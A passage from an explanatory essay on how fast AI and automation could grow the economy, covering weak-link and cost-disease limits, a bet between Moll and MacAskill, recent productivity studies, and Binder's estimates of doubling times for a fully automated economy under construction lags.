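| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 22% |
| 33% | 2.5 times | 3 times | Impossible |

An economy that grows 10 percent a year for 15 years becomes 4.2 times as large, which is above the ceiling in the last row. If a third of the economy stood still, no improvement elsewhere could produce that much growth.

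Builders in the United States complete about 1.5 million homes a year, including apartments, which adds roughly 1 percent to the 150 million or so that already exist. Those existing homes keep providing shelter even if nobody builds faster. But because there are so many of them, faster construction would take a long time to make homes plentiful. If robots tripled the number of homes built each year, the housing stock would grow by about 3 percent a year and take 23 years to double.

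The 4.5 percent figure doesn't reflect other industries' need for buildings. A warehouse company with better robots may still need more warehouses, and AI companies have had to wait for data centres and the power to run them. In the formula, the output of "the rest" might not rise tenfold without more buildings. Industries can get more output from the buildings they already have, but only up to a point. A factory that runs one eight-hour shift could run three, and an owner can often fit better machines into the same space.

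The small share therefore seems the better one to use for the next few years, when most activity can continue in existing buildings. Over 15 years or more, a share closer to 20 percent seems more realistic, because firms would need new premises and people with higher incomes would want better homes. This choice of share is a judgement. The drag on growth also depends on how slow the sector is. For the economy to average 10 percent growth a year, the rest would need to grow by about 22 percent a year if the 20 percent sector stood still, but by about 16 percent if that sector grew by 2 percent a year.

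### The case for growth of 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth. Normally, each added machine raises output by less than the one before, because there are too few people to work with the machines. If machines can replace people, that limit disappears, and even an undergraduate textbook model can produce explosive growth.

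They consider such an explosion very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because five assumptions would all have to hold:

- **Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.** Construction is a long way from this.
- **People keep spending heavily on what machines make.** Cost disease works against this. Spending may shift to messy jobs that machines can't do, to goods that need scarce physical inputs, or to services that people value because a person provides them.
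- **Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.** A firm that doubts it will find customers won't build the factory.
- **AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.**
- **AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.**

The outcome requires five things at once, but they are not independent, since AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. If each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five would therefore be higher than the 17 percent it would be if they were independent. The fifth may not be necessary if existing machines can build more machines fast enough.

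Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline and stress that it is not a forecast. Doubts about the five assumptions are reasons to doubt 10 percent growth, but they don't show that 4 or 5 percent is more likely than 3 or 7. As an illustration, under the weak-link formula, if a fifth of the economy didn't grow and the rest grew by a remarkable 6 percent a year, total growth would average 4.3 percent a year over 15 years.

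Moll has also bet on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Three other people made similar bets with each other, bringing the total to $240,000 against $60,000. Imas did not take part. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person has risen by 15 percent within a year. The bettors measure the rise from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

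At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, which suggests that Moll thinks the chance is lower. But the bet doesn't test his baseline, because he would still win if growth reached 12 percent a year, more than twice what he considers reasonable.

### Would effort shift to the bottleneck?

Weak links create a strong incentive to fix them. Take the economy in which a 20 percent sector stands still while the rest improves tenfold, so that output rises 3.6 times. Further improvement elsewhere, even without limit, could raise output only to 5 times its original level. Merely doubling the slow sector's output would raise it to

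1 / (0.2/2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 5.6 times.

Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti leave this incentive out. In their model, every new idea improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern, and nobody can choose to work on the task that is holding back the rest. In practice, researchers and investors would choose the most profitable tasks. Coey also points out that AI could make people better at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them, for example by helping an electrician find a fault. He doubts that data from the past 40 years can show how ideas will develop once AI produces them. He concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building models that include them.

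The history of construction gives reason not to rely too much on this reply. Rising construction prices since 1970 should have rewarded anyone who found a better method, yet measured productivity fell, and Katerra failed even though investors had put billions of dollars into it. Research also cannot remove legal limits on what people may build.

AI might change that record if it produced general-purpose workers instead of better tools. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work by around the end of this decade. On that view, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, because people would no longer be the weak link. The post predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than double the rate in Jones's faster case, and expects the remaining limits to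 be constraints such as energy.

The argument is sound if its premise is right, but there is little evidence for the premise. The evidence is mainly AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, such as the growing length of the tasks a model can complete, and early results on robot dexterity. The blogger simply asserts that physical work will follow the same pattern. A good test would be whether machines can rewire an old building, one of the tasks Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

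### Would richer people want more houses?

The formula assumes that as people get richer, they want more of everything in roughly the same proportions, which is doubtful for houses. A family whose income rises tenfold might want a better home, but probably not ten homes, and might prefer to spend the extra money on medical care, travel or entertainment. If the slow sector's share of spending stayed at 20 percent instead of climbing to 71 percent, an economy whose other sectors grew by 10 percent a year would keep growing by 8 percent a year.

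This reply is weaker where location matters, because rich people compete for homes near good jobs, schools and beaches, and builders can't make more of those places. Extra income then raises the price of land, and housing takes a larger share of spending even though nobody gets a larger home. Where the law allows, taller buildings would let more people live in these places.

New demand might also go to another slow sector. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects people whose basic needs are met to spend more on things they value because a particular person made or provided them. He compares this change to the move of 40 percent of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. A live concert or a handmade table would lose its appeal if machines produced it, so productivity in this sector could hardly grow. Measured growth would slow because people chose to buy such things,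 not because they couldn't get what they wanted. GDP growth would be a poor guide to how much better off they were.

### What the productivity data show so far

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. In an analysis largely completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, find that the pickup mostly began before the current generation of AI. More firms were using AI, but most still used it lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity.

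Two other studies from the Federal Reserve System provide similar evidence. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small group of industries accounts for most of the rise in productivity since late 2022. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall change. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in which the gains they perceived were larger than the gains in measured productivity.

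These data cannot yet separate the effect of weak links from that of slow adoption. Prices may be a better early sign of weak links, because when demand for something outgrows its supply, its price rises before total output shows any effect. Carollo and colleagues report that the AI boom has already raised prices enough to increase overall inflation.

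## How fast could a fully automated economy grow if factories still took months to build?

A fully automated economy could double its physical output about every 14 months if it reinvested everything it made, even allowing for construction lags. This estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. His calculation assumes that machines do all the work of making more machines, unlike weak-link models, in which growth stays slow because people still do some essential tasks.

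Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year. Binder's series adds a detailed account of what each copy would need.

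### What it takes to copy an economy

Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder's main calculation combines tables for 398 sectors in 2017 with figures on the buildings and equipment each sector uses and how fast they wear out.

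The calculation is easiest to follow in an economy with only one product. Suppose that producing a dollar of output a year uses up 45 cents of materials and energy, wears out 7 cents of equipment, and requires 60 cents of capital. That leaves 48 cents to build new capital, so the economy can grow at a rate of

0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8 a year.

The economy's 398 sectors depend on each other's output. The steel industry needs machines, for example, and the machine industry needs steel, so all the sectors have to expand together. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate they can all sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it.

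In that mix, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Construction therefore matters far more to an economy that is copying itself than its present share of GDP suggests. Such an economy could not grow this fast if building sites still depended on a limited number of people.

Binder considers an economy in which computing replaces all workers and robots do the manual work. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, would replace more than a hundred workers.

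Output would double every 1.2 years if factories kept their present hours, and every 0.9 years if they ran day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, though he writes that it would not affect growth significantly.

### The lag equation

These rates assume that new capital is useful at once. To see what a construction lag does, suppose that each unit of capital produces *A* units of new capital a year, and that new capital takes *T* years to become useful. The capital that comes into use today is then what a smaller economy produced *T* years ago:

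d*K*/d*t* = *A* × *K*(*t* − *T*),

where *K* is the amount of capital in use. If capital grows steadily at a rate *g*, the amount in use *T* years ago was e^(−*gT*) times today's. Substituting this gives

*g* = *A* × e^(−*gT*).

Here *g* is a continuously compounded annual growth rate, so the economy doubles every ln 2 / *g* years. At a rate of 0.8, the economy is 2.2 times as large after a year.

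The growth rate appears on both sides because a lag has a larger effect when growth is faster. If a factory takes two years to build, an economy growing 2 percent a year will be about 4 percent larger when the factory opens than when construction began, while an economy that doubles every year will be four times as large.

With *A* = 0.8 and a half-year lag, the solution is *g* = 0.594, since 0.8 × e^(−0.297) = 0.594. The table gives the doubling time for several lags and shows what happens if capital becomes ten times as productive.

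| Lag | Doubling time, *A* = 0.8 | Doubling time, *A* = 8 | Increase in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 1 month | 10 times |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 3.5 months | 4.0 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 5 months | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 8 months | 2.7 times |

With a two-year lag, making capital ten times as productive raises growth less than threefold. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) similarly concludes that when a technology takes much longer to install than to pay for its own expansion, the rate at which installations finish limits how fast it can spread.

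Growth might also be uneven. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proves that such an economy has exactly one steady growth rate, but that output oscillates on the way to it. Investors could build too many factories at once and then too few.

The lag *T* is shorter than the time a project takes to build, because builders commit materials and labour gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, builders pour the first concrete a year before it becomes useful, but they may install the last machine only a few days before it does. Binder therefore takes the effective lag to be about half the building time, so a two-year lag in the table describes a project that takes about four years.

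Projects also differ in length, which shortens the doubling time slightly. If they average two years but vary widely, with many short projects and a few very long ones, the doubling time is about 1.6 years instead of 1.8, because the factories that finish early start producing more capital while the others are still under construction.

### Lags for buildings and equipment

Binder applies the same reasoning to all 398 sectors, with one lag for buildings and other structures and another for equipment. The table shows annual growth rates, with doubling times in years in brackets. The figures are for an economy that runs its factories day and night and reinvests all its output.

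| Equipment lag | No lag for structures | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.68 (1.0) | 0.60 (1.2) | 0.49 (1.4) |
| 3 months | 0.70 (1.0) | 0.63 (1.1) | 0.57 (1.2) | 0.47 (1.5) |
| 6 months | 0.64 (1.1) | 0.58 (1.2) | 0.54 (1.3) | 0.46 (1.5) |

The longest lags reduce growth by about 40 percent. A two-year lag reduces growth less here than in the simple equation because it applies only to structures, which make up about half the capital this economy needs. Lags in making and installing equipment reduce growth about as much as construction lags of the same length.

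The next table adds each obstacle in turn. The lags are one month for equipment and six months for structures, which means building times of about a year for structures.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate a year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Higher costs of mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction and equipment lags | 0.59 | 1.2 |
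| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Lags of these lengths add only about two months to the doubling time, while consumption adds a year. If factories kept their current operating hours, the final doubling time would be about three years.

Energy could become a larger obstacle than the table suggests. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use most of the remaining oil. Before accounting for lags and consumption, an economy running on fossil fuels would grow at 0.79 a year, compared with 0.50 for one running on nuclear power and 0.45 for one running entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs.

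### How much would people reinvest?

Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that people would save far more if saving paid this well. He uses a standard formula from economics,

growth = (*r* − ρ) / θ,

where *r* is the highest growth rate the economy could sustain. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now, and θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to having less now and more later. Estimates of θ mostly range from 1 to 2. If ρ is close to zero, people would choose to grow at between half the maximum rate and the full rate.

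The formula treats society as one planner with a long horizon. Economists estimated θ from choices people made at ordinary rates of return, and nobody has had to decide how much to consume when capital could double in a year. Binder also gives a simpler example in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. Saving half of output is still a very high rate, but consumption would also double every 20 months.

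He expects competition to keep reinvestment high. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore hold down consumption, though voters who expected to become rich soon might prefer to start spending.

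Another doubt is whether anyone would want so many goods. One reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder calculates that giving everyone worldwide the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is enough unmet need for at least three doublings. The people who need the goods would also have to be able to pay for them, which is one of the conditions for explosive growth that Moll and Imas doubt.

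### Better methods and longer waits

So far, Binder has assumed that every sector uses the methods of 2017, with robots in place of people. He also estimates how fast the economy could grow if it chose methods that suit cheap labour and expensive delays. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

The best-supported change is to stop paying for things that exist only because people work there, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With building times cut to the fastest on record, this alone gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Three less certain changes bring it down to about six months:

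- **Better management.** In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.
- **Less durable equipment.** If the economy doubles every year, it becomes a billion times as large over the life of a 30-year machine. Almost all of the machine's useful life comes when it no longer matters, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner is a better investment.
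- **More robot labour per machine.** Factories now use expensive equipment to save on wages. With cheap robots, many of them could use simpler equipment and more labour.

Older production methods could also speed up growth, because American factories in 1947 used more labour and less capital for each unit of output. In Binder's calculation, the doubling time falls below five months if each of 97 sectors uses the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and most of the other changes are made too. This is much more speculative, because many products have changed since 1947, and the records show what factories bought but not whether anyone could rebuild those factories today.

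Lags also matter more when production methods are faster. If *A* is 2 in the lag equation, output doubles every four months with no lag and every ten months with a one-year lag. An economy that adopted all these methods but still took two years to build a factory would therefore grow at less than half the rate it would reach with no lag.

In an even more speculative calculation about solar power, a grid with thin, short-lived panels and some storage might repay the energy used to make it in about ten days. Here too, including the energy and time needed to build the factories slows growth. It raises the minimum doubling time to 16 days, and each day materials spend in transit raises it further. The calculation relies on some technology that is not yet used on a large scale.

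### The first doubling takes longest

The doubling times above assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes many consumer goods but few machine tools and hardly any capable robots, so its mix would have to change before it could grow at full speed. Binder models this change using 71 broad sectors. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two.

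Production of machinery and metals could double within months, because these industries are a small part of today's economy and could draw resources from the rest of it. Electricity is harder to expand because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital per unit of output. Since every factory needs energy, electricity production is a better guide to the size of the whole economy than the number of robots, which would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

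Construction lags matter much more during this period. New machine factories must open before they can equip the factories that supply power plants, and the power plants then take time to build. In the model, adding a one-year lag for all capital delays the first doubling of energy by more than three years.

The next table compares this delay with the effect of lags on later growth. The later doubling times come from the lag equation, with half of output reinvested (*A* = 0.4). The times for the first doubling assume very high saving, and the last of these extends the model's trend.

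| Building time | Effective lag | First doubling of energy | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | About 9 years | 2.8 years |

Large American factories now take an average of 27.7 months to build after ground-breaking, which implies an effective lag of about 14 months. With that lag, the first doubling of energy would take about six years and later doublings about 2.4 years each. These estimates are a little pessimistic because they apply the same lag to equipment, which usually arrives sooner. If robots could build every factory as fast as Tesla built its Shanghai plant, in 168 working days, the lag would fall to about four months.

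*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches a similar result with a simpler calculation. It estimates that power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, ignoring permits. In its example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years.

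Rushing investment could also waste money. In Epoch AI's growth model, described in *GATE* (2025), very fast investment in computing loses part of its value to adjustment costs. Under one illustrative setting, a company that tried to double its computing capacity in a year would lose about 70 percent of what it spent. Binder's model has fixed delays but no such penalty, so doubling investment always produces twice as much capital later. Large deposits and rising prices for turbines and memory during the data-centre boom suggest that some penalty is realistic.

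### The fastest growth on record

South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2 percent a year at its fastest, and China's electricity production grew by an average of about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, South Korea's capital would double in 5.6 years and China's electricity production in 5.2. The growth rates come from *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer who builds AI systems.

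Binder's first doubling of electricity takes four years, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year. That is a third faster than China managed, but it seems possible for an economy with tireless workers. The second doubling takes two years, which requires growth of 41 percent a year, about three times China's rate.

Both countries needed people to build and run everything, so their records do not show how fast an automated economy could grow. But they could buy machines and designs that richer countries had already developed, while an automated world economy would have no richer partner to buy from. Their records also reflect the problems of real projects, such as late parts and misjudged demand, most of which Binder's model leaves out.

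The forum post's author thinks past rates are weak evidence about future limits, because much of the cost of complex equipment comes from skilled labour. A hospital scanner costs over a million dollars largely because specialists make it in small numbers. If AI did the specialists' work, the same materials could produce many more scanners. The author also notes that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy powered only by today's panels could not grow by more than about 100 percent a year unless it used energy more efficiently.

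### Permits and order backlogs

In his fastest cases, Binder assumes that regulation takes no time. This may be more realistic than it sounds, because waiting for a permit ties up little capital. A company that expects to need a site in three years can apply now. But if its output doubles every year, it has to apply for eight times as many sites as it needs today, and the permit office has to process all those applications. Software might handle the plan checks, but public hearings and lawsuits would be much harder to scale up at that pace.

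MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that if one country waived its permits and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. How soon depends on its size. Suppose its industry doubled every two and a half years while industry elsewhere grew 3 percent a year. If it started with 10 percent of world industry, it would overtake the rest of the world in about nine years, but if it started with 1 percent, it would need almost 19. Other governments might well change their rules before then, but a large country would put much more pressure on them than a small one.

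Binder also leaves out order backlogs, arguing that they show how many customers are waiting, not how long a product takes to make. That is correct if suppliers grow as fast as their customers, because the queue then gets no longer, but that assumption describes the first few years poorly. GE Vernova's turbine backlog would take almost six years to fill at its planned production rate, and an economy would need turbines, among other things, to double its electricity supply.

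The model of the first doubling limits each sector to its existing capacity. But it has only 71 sectors, so it groups turbine makers with manufacturers of farm machinery and printing presses, and assumes that spare capacity anywhere in the group can produce turbines. Robots might eventually make factories that flexible, but existing plants are not, because their tools are specialized.

### Could chips be the bottleneck?

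A reader of the series objected, more specifically, that chip production might not keep up. Every robot needs computing, and the most advanced chips come from a few extremely complex factories with long lead times. Even enormous spending might not double their output every year. The reader suggested chips could become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not at the first, but still thought industry would probably grow quickly.

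Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. A rough calculation supports him for the later stages of growth. Data centres account for about 0.5 percent of output in his fastest-growing economy. If everything in them took two years longer to produce than he assumes, an economy doubling every year would have to commit about four times as much to them, or 2 percent of output, which would slow growth only slightly.

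The answer is weaker for the first few years. A small industry can still delay others that cannot do without its product, and once the rush has begun, it is too late to expand the chip industry in advance. Binder conceded that he had not examined chips in detail and that the broad sectors in his data could hide a bottleneck. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chips, which do not need the most advanced manufacturing machines, might be much easier to produce in large numbers.

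The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is also very uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. He tests a case that requires ten times the central estimate. At a hundred times that estimate, a $425,000 server would replace little more than one worker, and chips would no longer be a minor expense. Binder accepts that very inefficient AI could slow growth considerably, but expects the cost of running it to keep falling.

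### Would every task be automated?

The results depend most on the assumption of full automation. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to doing all human work, but argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. He thinks the machinery is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work, including handling radioactive material, since the late 1940s.

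He also argues that a few remaining human tasks would not limit growth much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of labour. Like the higher weak-link estimates, this assumes that people can change occupations. But a 20-fold expansion takes more than four doublings, or about nine years at 2.2 years each, so they would have some time to retrain.

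Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables can show how much steel a robot economy would need, but not when a robot will be able to fit a kitchen.

Growth estimates differ even among people who assume full automation. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* uses a rate of about 18 percent a year, based on a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh. At that rate, the economy would double every 4.2 years, about half as fast as in Binder's case with consumption.

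Binder's figures also measure physical output, and he does not convert them into GDP. Because of cost disease, the number of factories could double in two years while measured GDP grew much more slowly. Moll could therefore win his bet against MacAskill even during an industrial explosion.
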